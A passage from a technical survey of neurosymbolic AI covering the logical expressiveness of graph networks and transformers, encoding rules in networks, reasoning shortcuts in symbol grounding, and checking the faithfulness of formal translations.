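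In *Putting Together Connectionism – Again*, Smolensky (1988) conceded most of this. He wrote that researchers had to scrap a model if its task grew even slightly, which he took as a sign of the field's immaturity. But he argued that networks are not limited to unary predicates. A network can represent the combination of a role and the thing that fills it, such as "kitchen" filling the role "the room on one side", and it can train on descriptions of several rooms at once. For the Chinese names, he proposed a slow network that applies explicit rules until practice has adjusted the fast one. He did not know whether a network could store a rule after being given it once.

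McCarthy's objection was only about what a system ends up knowing, not how it learns. Most of the theorems that bear on it don't cover learning either.

### Where one neuron per statement breaks down

The encodings of logic programs described earlier give each statement its own neuron. Covering GreaterThan for every ordered pair takes 100 neurons for ten objects and 10,000 for a hundred. There are infinitely many pairs of whole numbers, so no finite network can cover them all this way. More generally, Odense and d'Avila Garcez point out that with one neuron per atom (the smallest kind of statement that can be true or false), a network needs at least as many neurons as the knowledge base has atoms. Even a finite domain can be too large, since there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey.

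The usual solution, as in Logic Tensor Networks, is to give the network the objects as input and reuse one output neuron for every atom of a relation. The network then doesn't have to grow with the number of atoms, but rules become harder to enforce. Transitivity, for example, connects three atoms, which now come from three separate runs of the network, and nothing in the network's structure ensures that the three outputs satisfy the rule.

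### Graph networks and the butler's pantry

Graph neural networks take relations as part of their input. To find the butler's pantry, a network can represent each room as a node and join adjoining rooms with edges. A kitchen starts with the vector (1, 0), a dining room with (0, 1) and any other room with (0, 0). In each layer, every node adds up its neighbours' vectors and combines the total with its own. A room next to one kitchen and one dining room gets the total (1, 1), and the network can output "pantry" wherever both numbers are at least 1. The same weights work for every room in a house of any size.

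*The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020) shows that if nodes receive information only from their neighbours, the first-order properties such a network can express are exactly those definable in graded modal logic. Formulas in this logic, like the pantry rule, start at one node and follow edges outwards, as in "at least two neighbours have a neighbour with a stove".

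Many graph networks also have a readout, which adds up the vectors of all nodes and passes the total back to each node. These networks can express everything in C², the part of first-order logic that uses only two variables but can count, as in "there are at least three". Barceló and colleagues left open whether the networks can express anything more. d'Avila Garcez and Odense list the networks and C² as equivalent, but Hauke and Wałęga (2025), in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2*, proved that the networks can express more.

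Hauke and Wałęga's counterexample is the property of being a strict order, in which any two objects are comparable and the relation is transitive. The usual definition of transitivity needs three variables, and they prove that no formula of C² can define strict orders another way. For example, for any formula that nests quantifiers three deep and counts up to five, their construction gives a strict order of 33 objects and a graph that is not a strict order but that the formula cannot distinguish from it.

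A network can recognise the order by counting. If any two objects are comparable and every object has a different number of objects above it, the relation must be a strict order. With an edge from each digit to every smaller one, the network works as follows for the digits 0 to 3:

| Digit | Larger digits | First layer: 10 to that power | Second layer: total over the larger digits |
|---|---|---|---|
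| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| 0 | 3 | 1,000 | 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 |

The readout checks that the first-layer numbers are all different and that each has as many zeros as the total next to it has ones. In rock, paper, scissors, each option loses to exactly one other, so all three first-layer numbers are 10 and the network rejects the graph.

Funk and Kojelis (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*, proved that a network can recognize a strict order using ordinary sums, without computing powers of ten, which would be unusual for a network layer. A graph with n nodes is a strict order exactly when it has n(n − 1)/2 edges and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 paths of two steps. For ten digits, that means 45 edges and 120 paths, and any other graph with ten nodes and 45 edges has more paths. The network can get n by adding up 1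 over all nodes, n² by adding up n, and n³ by adding up n². Six layers are enough for any number of nodes.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent every whole number only up to 2²⁴, or 256³, so a network that uses them would have to round n³ for 257 objects.

These networks can express some properties that C² cannot, but they cannot express all of first-order logic. For example, a ring of six nodes and a graph of two separate triangles have the same number of nodes, and every node has two neighbours. If all the nodes in both graphs start with identical vectors, they still have identical vectors after every layer. The network therefore cannot distinguish nodes that belong to a triangle from nodes that don't, although first-order logic can express this property with three variables.

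The network above also needs all 45 comparisons as input, so it recognises an order rather than deriving one. Suppose it received only a chain of a thousand otherwise identical objects, with an edge from each to the next smaller one. Information travels one edge per layer, so a six-layer network would give the same vector to all objects far from both ends and could not determine which of two such objects is greater. A logic program could determine this by applying transitivity as many times as necessary.

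The main results for first-order properties are:

| Graph network | What it can express | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Information from neighbours only | Graded modal logic | Exact match |
| Sums over neighbours and over the whole graph | All of C² and some other properties | Lower bound |
| The same, on graphs with a fixed limit on neighbours per node | Graded modal logic with counting over the whole graph | Exact match |
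| Any readout, but a fixed limit on how high each node can count its neighbours | The same | Exact match |

Funk and Kojelis proved the last two results. The logic in both is weaker than C². The third row covers much practical data, such as molecules and road networks, where each atom or junction has few neighbours. The extra power comes from combining unlimited counting of neighbours with unlimited counting over the whole graph.

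Graph networks can also express properties outside first-order logic, such as having more neighbouring bedrooms than bathrooms. Funk and Kojelis cite a 2024 result by Michael Benedikt and colleagues that covers these properties too. It shows that networks that use sums over neighbours and bounded activation functions can express exactly the same properties as a modal logic that can compare counts.

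All these theorems show that suitable weights exist, and the constructions choose them by hand. Barceló and colleagues trained networks on artificial data that followed formulas of C². Networks without a readout had difficulty fitting even the training data, while those with one also worked on graphs larger than any in that data. These results are encouraging for the formulas they tried, but they do not show that training would find the counting method for strict orders.

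### An upper bound for transformers

In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that first-order logic with majority quantifiers can describe any transformer of limited precision. A majority quantifier can express "most tokens are the letter x", which no single formula of ordinary first-order logic can express for sequences of every length. A transformer can easily compute this because attention can average over all positions.

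The theorem applies to transformers with a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the length adds a constant number of bits. For each such transformer, a single formula gives the same yes-or-no answer as the transformer on inputs of every length.

d'Avila Garcez and Odense list this as an equivalence too, but it is an upper bound. Every such transformer has a formula, but the proof does not provide a transformer for every formula. The bound also covers only a single pass through the network. A language model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back makes many passes, so the bound does not limit it in the same way. The theorem has no bearing on which formulas training is likely to produce, but whatever training produces must stay within the bound.

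### Fibred networks and fibred logics

*From Neural Networks to Logical Theories* (El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2025) aims to give a single account of graph networks and transformers. The idea goes back to work that d'Avila Garcez, a co-author, did with the logician Dov Gabbay in 2004.

Fibring neural networks is an idea taken from modal logic, in which a statement can be true in some possible worlds and false in others. "Necessarily P" is true in a world if P is true in every world accessible from it. Fibring combines several modal logics by letting the evaluation of a formula move from a world in one logic to a world in another. In a fibred network, one network pauses at a certain layer, and its values determine the weights and input of a second network. The second network's output then replaces some of the first network's values, and the first network continues.

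El Harzli and colleagues prove that for every such network with true-or-false inputs, a formula of fibred modal logic is true exactly when the network outputs "true". They call this an exact correspondence, but it matches the networks with only a fragment of the logic, and two features of the proof make it less informative than it sounds:

- The formula includes a list of every input that the first network accepts when it runs by itself. With 30 inputs, the list could have up to a billion entries.
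- The formula depends only on the first network and on how the networks fit together. Two fibred networks can share a formula and still give different answers, because the rest of their behaviour is in the possible worlds. El Harzli and colleagues construct these worlds by running the network and treating two worlds as mutually accessible when the rest of the network gives the same output for both.

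The formula is therefore not a description that somebody could use in place of the network.

For graph networks and transformers, the result is also non-uniform, meaning that different inputs can need different formulas. A graph network needs a separate formula for each graph and node, and a transformer for each sequence length and position. This is a much weaker requirement than a single formula for all inputs, because any function of a fixed number of true-or-false inputs can be written out as a table. The proof also assumes hard attention, which gives weight only to the highest-scoring positions, and neurons whose values stay between 0 and 1.

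El Harzli and colleagues acknowledge that the result is non-uniform. Finding a single logic that exactly matches transformers is still an open problem. The researchers hope to find what the separate formulas have in common and use it to extract rules from trained networks, but the theorem does not depend on how a network got its weights.

### What it means for a network to encode a rule

Comparing results like these requires a definition of encoding that does not depend on the type of network or logic. Odense and d'Avila Garcez propose one with three parts:

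- The encoding map i assigns a set of interpretations to each state of the network. An interpretation is one way of making all the atoms true or false. Hidden neurons have no effect on the map.
- The set X_inf contains the states that the network approaches in the long run, whether it settles in one state or keeps cycling through several.
- The aggregation function Agg combines the interpretations of those states into one set, usually by union or intersection.

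The interpretations that the network N represents are then

M_N = Agg({i(x) : x in X_inf})

As before, the network is a neural model of a knowledge base L if M_N is not empty and L is true in every member of M_N. It is a semantic encoding of L if, in addition, everything true in every member of M_N follows from L.

One example is a network with two neurons, A and B. Each has a bias of 2, a connection of weight −1 to itself and a connection of weight −1.5 to the other. A neuron outputs 1 if the sum of its bias and weighted inputs is at least 0.

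| State (A, B) | Total for A | Total for B | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 2 − 1 = 1 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | (0, 0) |

From any starting point, the network ends up alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so these two states make up X_inf. If 1 means true and 0 means false, the states represent "both false" and "both true". The union of their interpretations contains exactly those in which A and B have the same truth value, so the network is a semantic encoding of "A if and only if B". If M_N were defined by intersection instead of union, it would be empty, because no interpretation makes A both true and false.

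A network that always settled in (1, 1) would be a neural model of "A if and only if B" but not a semantic encoding of it, because A would be true throughout M_N even though it does not follow from the rule. Badreddine and colleagues' experiment with "A or B" had the same problem, because every run ended with both statements true.

Intersection suits networks that represent one atom at a time. When the digit network receives an 8 and a 3 and outputs 1, this state represents the set of all interpretations in which that 8 is greater than that 3, whatever is true of other pairs. Intersecting the sets for all possible inputs leaves one interpretation, in which every pair has the truth value the network gives it.

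### The triviality objection

The definition is trivial to satisfy because it places no limits on the encoding map. For example, a single neuron that always settles at 1 encodes arithmetic if one maps that state to the interpretations that satisfy the rules of arithmetic, and it would encode other rules, such as tax law, under a different map.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez raise this objection themselves and compare it with an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. He argued that one can pair the states of any physical system with the states of any automaton so that the system counts as running it. John Searle similarly said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. If everything runs every program, saying that the brain runs one explains nothing about the mind.

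They respond by restricting the map so that it preserves some of the logic's structure. For example, each atom could have its own neuron, or some neurons could represent objects and others predicates. One could also require that small changes in the network's state produce small changes in interpretation.

The restrictions limit how a network can be read, but they leave some freedom. If someone read B's neuron in the two-neuron network backwards, so that 0 means true, the network would encode "exactly one of A and B is true". The formal definition of one neuron per atom rules this out, because it requires the same reading for every neuron. But someone could still read both neurons backwards, and a network that always settles in (1, 1) would then encode "neither A nor B" instead of "A and B".

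d'Avila Garcez and Odense add a practical criterion, borrowed from replies to Searle. A computation helps to explain an organism only if it does the organism some good, and similarly, an encoding is interesting only if it affects how well the network learns its data. They concede that nobody has yet produced a general set of conditions that a good map must meet.

The reply is adequate for KBANN and similar systems, whose designers fix the map before they choose the weights. It is weaker when someone looks for logic in an already trained network, because they can always find some if the map is flexible enough. The same worry applies to the fibring result, because its possible worlds come from the network's own computations.

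### Whether an encoded rule survives training

D'Avila Garcez and Odense acknowledge that training is not mathematically guaranteed to preserve a rule written into the weights, even if the rule is relevant to the data. They give no experiment that measures how often training erases such a rule.

A rule in KBANN can stop working if training changes its weights too much. In the earlier example, "A if B, C, D and not E", the weighted sum is only two above the threshold when the conditions hold. If training lowers each of the three positive weights from 4 to 3.3, the sum falls below the threshold and the rule no longer works. Larger initial weights would let the rule tolerate larger changes but would also make a wrong rule harder to correct.

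The clearest evidence in the studies described so far comes from Ngan and colleagues' work on chest X-rays. Retraining changed the doctor's rules, though the training objective included nothing to preserve them.

Knowledge built into the architecture, as with softmax, is safer because it holds whatever the weights are. But few rules can take this form.

According to d'Avila Garcez and Odense, adding a rule to the loss function would help if it only removed the training runs that break the rule and left the relative proportions of the others unchanged. Suppose that, without the rule, 10% of runs end in the correct interpretation and 40% end in one that satisfies the rule. Adding the rule would then raise the chance of reaching the correct interpretation to 0.10/0.40 = 25%. They acknowledge that real training may not behave like this, because a new term can change the shape of the loss unpredictably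 and even make the correct interpretation harder to reach. They present the condition as a guideline for designing better learning algorithms.

### Consequences for integrated and hybrid systems

The graph results are the most encouraging for integration. "Propositional fixation" no longer fairly describes what networks can represent, at least when someone supplies the relations as a graph. The exact matches also let a designer check in advance whether a network can represent a rule. If it can't, as with triangles, a symbolic program in a hybrid system can find the triangles and pass the result to the network as an extra input.

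The upper bound means that a transformer cannot do some reasoning in one pass, however well it is trained. An integrated system would need more layers or repeated passes for such problems, while a hybrid system can send them to a solver. The bound doesn't help decide how to handle problems below it, where a transformer may be able to represent the answer but fail to learn it.

The fibring result has no immediate practical use for either design. An integrated system needs a method for turning rules into weights, which the theorem does not supply. A hybrid system needs messages that a symbolic program can use, and formulas that change with input length are poorly suited to serve as those messages.

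The clearest advantage of hybrid systems is that training the network does not alter their rules, which are stored in a separate program. The builders of an integrated system have to check after each round of training that the rules are still there. They can do this by testing the network or by extracting its rules, though the extracted rules may not exactly match the network's behavior.

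## Whether both modules give a symbol the same meaning

Training a network cannot change rules stored in a separate program. But those rules use symbols such as "red light", and the program has no direct access to the road. It relies on the network to apply each symbol to the right things, and a network can apply a symbol to the wrong things and still get every answer right. Marra and colleagues name this problem as one of the field's two major challenges, along with the amount of computation required.

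The general difficulty is explaining how symbols can have a meaning that does not depend on a human reader. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described this in 1990 as the symbol grounding problem. He distinguished discrimination, which means giving different things different symbols, from identification, which means giving each thing the right symbol. For example, a network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 discriminates perfectly between the digits but does not identify either one.

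### Two reasoning shortcuts

A reasoning shortcut is a solution that satisfies the rules and the labels while giving symbols unintended meanings. In Marra and colleagues' example, a network reads three images of digits, and the only constraint is that the first digit plus the second equals the third. The network can satisfy this constraint by reading every image as 0.

More data does not remove this fault. Suppose the network assigns every image of the digit d the same number, f(d). The rule then requires f(a) + f(b) = f(a + b) whenever a + b is at most 9.

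1. For two zeros, f(0) + f(0) = f(0), so f(0) = 0.
2. Adding 1 repeatedly gives f(2) = 2 × f(1), f(3) = 3 × f(1) and so on up to f(9) = 9 × f(1).
3. Since f(9) is a single digit, f(1) must be 0 or 1.

The network reads every digit correctly if f(1) = 1 and reads every digit as 0 if f(1) = 0. This argument already uses every possible combination of digits, so adding more images would leave the same two solutions. More varied data helps only when some combinations are missing. For example, if the training images showed only the digits 0 to 4, the network could also double every digit, and adding larger digits would rule that out.

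Perfect accuracy does not reveal the fault either, because the test images have no labels apart from the rule, and the network satisfies the rule on all of them. A single labelled image of a 7 would reveal it in this idealised case, because 7 × f(1) = 7 only if f(1) = 1.

The two modules are much less likely to give a symbol different meanings in the usual digit-addition task, where the label gives the sum as a number. If the network reads each image separately, two images of a 7 with the label 14 force it to read each one as 7.

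*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the second example. A car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and its network is trained only on labels for whether to stop. The network can learn to represent pedestrians as red lights, since both lead to the same decision. The mistake matters when someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

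| On the road | Network's symbols | Car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | goes | goes |
| Red light | red light | stops | goes |
| Pedestrian | red light | stops | goes, but should stop |
| Both | red light | stops | goes, but should stop |

The shortcut also undermines explanations and formal proofs, two of the main attractions of symbolic reasoning. If a user asks why the car stopped for a pedestrian, the system's explanation is that there was a red light. A proof that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is true would be valid but useless, because the symbol is never true when somebody is on the road.

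The survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) points out that shortcuts do no harm if the only aim is to get correct answers on the original task. It describes a game in which an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem before reaching a door. The agent can confuse the two items and still play perfectly, because it can collect them in either order. The confusion becomes a problem in a new task that needs only one of them.

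### When shortcuts exist

Marconato and colleagues found a way to count the shortcuts in a task before training anything. Let g be the true symbols for an input, β the rule that turns symbols into an answer, and α a map from the true symbols to those the network predicts. The number of shortcuts is

(number of maps α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

The subtraction excludes the correct map, the one that leaves every symbol unchanged. The formula covers only deterministic shortcuts, in which the network always makes the same substitution. It also assumes that the input determines the true symbols and that the symbols determine the answer.

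In one example, a pair of bits has the label 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. A network that sees both bits at once could map each of the four possible pairs to any of the four, giving 4⁴ = 256 maps. Each label fits two pairs, so a map that preserves the labels has two choices for each pair. That leaves 2⁴ = 16 maps, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. If the same network reads each bit separately, it can only read bits correctly, swap 0 and 1, always output 0, or always output 1. Of these, only swapping is a shortcut.

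The number of shortcuts grows quickly. If a car may go only when there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian, the other seven combinations of these three symbols all mean "stop". An unrestricted network then has 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts, even if the training data cover every combination. Similarly, in Tsamoura and Michael's chess task, the label "safe" fits both a white queen and bishop on two particular squares and a rook and knight on the same squares.

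The formula also shows what a designer can change. The rule determines which answers are right, and the training data determine the inputs for which the map must preserve those answers. The network's architecture limits which maps are possible, and a different training objective can rule out some of those that remain.

To check that shortcuts occur in practice, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks on data that contained every combination of symbols. One task was to tell whether three bits contained an odd number of ones, and the other was to add two handwritten digits. They kept 30 networks per method that fitted the labels almost perfectly, and report how many had learned a shortcut:

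| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two digits | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Either task, with each bit or digit read separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A network that processes both digits at once can read a 4 and a 5 as a 3 and a 6, which have the same sum. Reading the digits separately prevents this because the network has to read a 4 the same way whatever is next to it. For the three bits, even swapping 0 and 1 no longer works, because it turns an odd number of ones into an even number.

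### Scoring the symbols as well as the answers

A network that reads each digit separately can still give digits the wrong meanings when the training data leave out some combinations. In another of Marconato and colleagues' tasks, the networks saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network could therefore swap even digits with odd ones and still get every training sum right. For example, 4 and 8 have the same sum as 5 and 7.

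The study scored the sums and the digits separately, using the F₁ score, which combines the share of a network's identifications that are right with the share of cases it finds. Out of a maximum of 100, the three methods scored between 85.1 and 99.3 for the sums but between 0.1 and 0.3 for the digits. Random guessing would score about 10 for the digits, so the networks had learned to misread them systematically.

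The 2024 benchmark suite rsbench made such double scoring easier. It provides tasks prone to shortcuts, from arithmetic to driving, and a tool that estimates how many shortcuts a task has. The tool writes the conditions on the map α as a propositional formula and approximately counts its solutions. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Takemura and colleagues (2026) instead use answer set programming to get a yes-or-no answer on whether the constraints leave only the intended meaning.

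Testing a trained network's symbols normally requires some data labeled with the correct symbols. One measure that uses such data is collapse, the share of possible symbols that the network never predicts. A network that reads every digit as 0 has a collapse of 90%, but one that swaps 0 and 1 has a collapse of zero, so this measure does not detect the swap. Without labeled symbols, one can train several networks and compare the symbols they predict. If the networks all get the answers right but disagree on the symbols, that is a sign of shortcuts, though agreement does not prove there are none.

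The evidence from realistic data is less clear. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on frames from real driving scenes, with 21 symbols, such as "road clear", and four possible actions.

| Training | Score for actions | Score for symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With a penalty for overusing some symbols | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With labels for the symbols | 68.2 | 60.5 |
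| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Training with labels for the symbols raised the symbol score by 21 points and lowered the action score by three. However, a network trained only to predict the symbols scored 60.3, so much of the gap between 39.4 and 100 reflects difficult images and poor annotations. For left turns, many annotations marked the relevant symbols as absent when they were present. Shortcuts therefore explain at most part of the errors, but the study's confusion matrices show that, for some actions, the network trained without symbol labels gave every scene the same set of symbols.

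### Assuming that symbols are independent

If the data cannot determine what a symbol means, the next best thing is for the network's probabilities to reflect that uncertainty. Most probabilistic systems assume that, for a given input, the network's predictions for different symbols are independent, so the probability of a combination is the product of the separate probabilities. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* that this assumption usually prevents the network from representing its uncertainty about what the symbols mean.

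Their main example uses pairs of images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the label is 1 if the two digits differ. If the network reads each image separately, the only shortcut is to swap the digits, reading 0 as 1 and 1 as 0. All 20 networks they trained got the labels right, but 11 had swapped the digits and were highly confident in their wrong readings.

For two different digits, a network aware of the ambiguity should give probability 0.5 to each of the two readings that fit the label. Under independence, the closest it can come is to give each image a 50% chance of being a 1:

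| Reading of the two images | Aware of both possibilities | Independent predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Probability that the digits differ | 1 | 0.5 |

The independent network can't express uncertainty about the digits without also becoming uncertain about an answer it could otherwise predict with certainty. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that this conflict makes awareness impossible except in extremely rare cases.

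They also trained a network that saw both images and gave a probability to each of the four combinations. It learned the even split in the second column while still getting the labels right. Besides dropping the independence assumption, they had to use a loss function that pulled the network towards an even split between the readings that fit the label, because flexible networks also tend to settle on one reading in ordinary training.

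Faronius and Dos Martires argued that earlier work on independence did not reflect the usual settings for these systems. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that the pair's test problem had no shortcuts, so it could not show the harm of assuming independence. Marra and colleagues make a different objection, that independence is "a modelling choice" and not a general requirement of neurosymbolic AI. DeepProbLog, for example, starts from independent random choices, but its rules can combine them into symbols that depend on one another.

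In the example, a programmer could add a hidden coin toss that decides whether to swap the two digits. If the network reads 1 and 0, the program then gives probability 0.5 to "1 and 0" and 0.5 to "0 and 1", the distribution that independent predictions could not express. Van Krieken and colleagues accept that such additions are possible but point out that people rarely make them, especially on shared benchmarks where the program is fixed. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust the confidence of typical current systems, but it does not limit what the languages can express.

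### What the remedies cost and achieve

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols themselves. Concept bottleneck models do this by training the network to predict human-defined concepts, such as "pedestrian", and basing the answer on those predictions. Labelling works well, but it gives up part of the appeal of neurosymbolic systems, their ability to learn from final answers alone. In the worst case, a flexible network needs labels for every combination of symbols, since it could learn the labelled combinations and still misclassify the rest.

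Partial remedies were unreliable in the experiment with even and odd digits. Each cell gives the score for the sums, then the score for the digits.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstructing the images | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Using all digits about equally | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
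| Labels for the digits | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Labels and equal use | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

Reconstruction requires the network to reproduce each image from its symbols, which discourages it from using one symbol for two different digits. Encouraging equal use of the digits takes less computation, since it only adds a term to the loss. Both remedies discourage the network from classifying every image as 0, but a network that swaps even and odd digits can satisfy both. Combining the two with labels worked far better than any single remedy for two of the three methods. Semantic loss still performed poorly, probably because its network predicts the sum through a separate layer and so depends less on the digits.

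Prototypes reduce the number of labels the network needs. The network compares each image with the average of a few labelled examples of each symbol and chooses the symbol whose average is closest. This works only if images of the same thing form a cluster in the network's internal representation. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports significant improvements from very few labels on the even-and-odd task, a logic task and the driving data. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* lists both prototypes and full symbol labels as preventing shortcuts in the arithmetic and logic tasks but not in driving.

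Training on several tasks at once needs no symbol labels. On a small data set of three pairs of digits, DeepProbLog's score for the digits was 0.0 when it learned from sums alone, 37.6 when it learned from products alone, and 99.8 when it learned from both. The other two methods improved to similar levels. This approach does require a second set of answers, and somebody has to find a task that removes the ambiguity.

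It is easy to misjudge whether a training set leaves only the correct reading of each symbol. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* states that training on the sums and products of the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2) does so, but swapping 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 changes neither the sums nor the products. Adding the pair (4, 2) would rule out this swap, because its sum of 6 and product of 8 fit only a 4 and a 2.

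Adding constraints takes an expert's time but requires no labels. In the driving example, an expert could add the constraint that a red and a green light never appear together. A network that represents pedestrians as red lights would break this constraint whenever somebody crosses at a green light. However, a network that represents red lights as pedestrians would still satisfy it, and the ambulance would then stop at every red light. For addition, no extra constraint is available because changing the rule would change the task. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) encodes rules and constraints in a single matrix and concludes that how a system couples its rules to the network plays a critical role in avoiding shortcuts.

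The training method can also affect the risk of shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that abductive learning has a lower risk than standard approaches, given a suitable measure of how far a corrected reading is from the network's own. But abductive learning did badly in Tsamoura and Michael's tests when an answer had many explanations, so its lower theoretical risk does not make it the better method overall.

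Some models leave the shortcuts in place but express uncertainty about the affected symbols, so users can tell which ones may be unreliable. A 2024 method called bears trains an ensemble of networks and pushes them towards different solutions. One network might represent pedestrians as red lights while another does the opposite, so their average is uncertain about both symbols but confident about green lights. Five to ten networks are enough in practice. NeSyDM, a later method, trains a single diffusion model that fills in the symbols step by step. Its confidence reflects its accuracy at least as well as that of bears.

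These warnings reduce the labeling needed for human correction, because a person can focus on the symbols about which the ensemble is most uncertain. In experiments, the bears ensemble needed fewer labels than a single network, which is often confident in a shortcut. Correcting symbols after training is harder. If a network has only swapped the names of the digits, a person can rename them, but if it classifies every digit as 0, renaming can't tell them apart.

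Large pretrained models could supply symbol labels at little cost, and some concept bottleneck models already use them for this. The pretrained models can probably distinguish many everyday concepts because they were trained on huge numbers of captioned images. But they also misidentify some basic visual concepts, and a network trained on their labels can learn the same mistakes.

### Formal statements that pass the checker

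A language model that translates a problem into logic or Lean can make the same kind of mistake, and the solver or proof checker cannot detect it. Consider the claim "If a whole number n is greater than 5 and less than 10, then n² is less than 100." Three faulty translations would have different effects:

| Fault in the formal statement | Can Lean accept a proof? | What could reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|
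| It omits "less than 10" | No, because n = 10 is a counterexample | Trying to disprove the statement |
| It says "less than 5 and greater than 10" | Yes, because no number meets both conditions and so anything follows | Trying to derive a contradiction from the conditions |
| It concludes that n² is less than 1,000 | Yes, because this is true but weaker | Comparing the statement with the original |

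A program can run the first two tests. The third is harder to automate because the English sentence has no formal definition to compare the statement against. A second model can translate the statement back into English, which makes differences easier to spot, but the translation can also hide an error.

Another possible test is to formalise the problem twice and use a prover to check whether the two versions are equivalent. Any two true mathematical statements are equivalent in the strict logical sense, including the correct claim and the one about 1,000, so the test is informative only if the prover is limited to simple steps in getting from one version to the other. Even then, both versions may contain the same misreading, just as several networks may learn the same shortcut.

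Counting the statements that a checker accepts is not enough to measure how often translations are faithful. Sarkar's unsolvable problems provide an indirect measure, because a solver that finds a solution to one must have been given a different problem. The weaker model's 79% with plain error messages is not a typical error rate, since it comes from only 14 problems and repeated repair attempts raised it. The method also misses any mistake that leaves the answer unchanged.

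Trying to disprove a formal statement is another partial check on its meaning. This exposed a missing condition in one of EUREKA's statements about programs, but it catches only statements that are too strong, not those that are too weak. EUREKA also checks that the model has not edited the theorem, but that check cannot detect a formal statement that was wrong from the start. Translating AlphaProof's olympiad problems by hand was safer for a result that people would compare with human scores.

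Language models can also invent faulty symbols and still answer accurately. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes a 2025 study by Stein and colleagues in which models had to name the relevant concepts in an input and write a program that used them. Some of the symbols had little to do with the input, yet the answers were highly accurate. The study calls these "symbol hallucinations". They resemble reasoning shortcuts but do not come from ambiguity in a fixed set of rules, so Marconato and colleagues' counting method does not apply to them directly.

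### Whether integrated systems avoid the problem

Some integrated systems avoid the problem because their inputs are already symbols, which the designer has grounded in advance. KBANN receives the letters of a DNA sequence, and a graph network that locates a butler's pantry receives a graph in which somebody has marked the kitchen, so neither has to identify a letter or a kitchen from pixels.

Networks that learn their symbols from raw data have no such protection. When Logic Tensor Networks read all the bits or digits together, every network that Marconato and colleagues kept had learned a shortcut, even with complete data. Reading each bit or digit separately prevented this. Researchers have also found shortcuts in SATNet, which uses internal vectors for both perception and reasoning. d'Avila Garcez and Odense argue that putting rules in the loss generally avoids representation problems,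 because the logic uses the same language as the data. They cite reasoning shortcuts as the best illustration of a problem that remains, which is choosing good background knowledge. But a shared language does not fix the meaning of a word that the data never label. If the rules include "pedestrian" and the only label is "stop", the network has to learn what counts as a pedestrian without labelled examples.

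In a fully integrated system, whether the meanings match depends on the mapping between neurons and atoms. Suppose a network contains the stopping rule in its weights, and its designer has decided that neuron 12 means "pedestrian". A theorem can establish that the network stops whenever neuron 12 is active, but only tests on images can show whether neuron 12 becomes active when somebody steps onto the road. The message that the network sends in a hybrid system needs the same kind of testing. Its symbols are easy to find and compare with labels, whereas an integrated network may spread "pedestrian" across hundreds of neurons.

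Learning the rules as well as the symbols makes the ambiguity worse. Suppose a system has to learn whether the sum of two digits is odd, and its training pairs never have an even digit first and an odd digit second. If the rule is fixed, a network that swaps even and odd digits still gets the missing pairs right. If the system also learns the rule, it can fit the training data perfectly and get those pairs wrong. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* reports that, when given labels for the symbols, such systems can learn to identify them accurately without learning the right rule. This is a problem for the neural-symbolic cycle, because rules extracted from such a network can have perfect fidelity on the training data and still be wrong.

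## Whether capable networks still need a symbolic module

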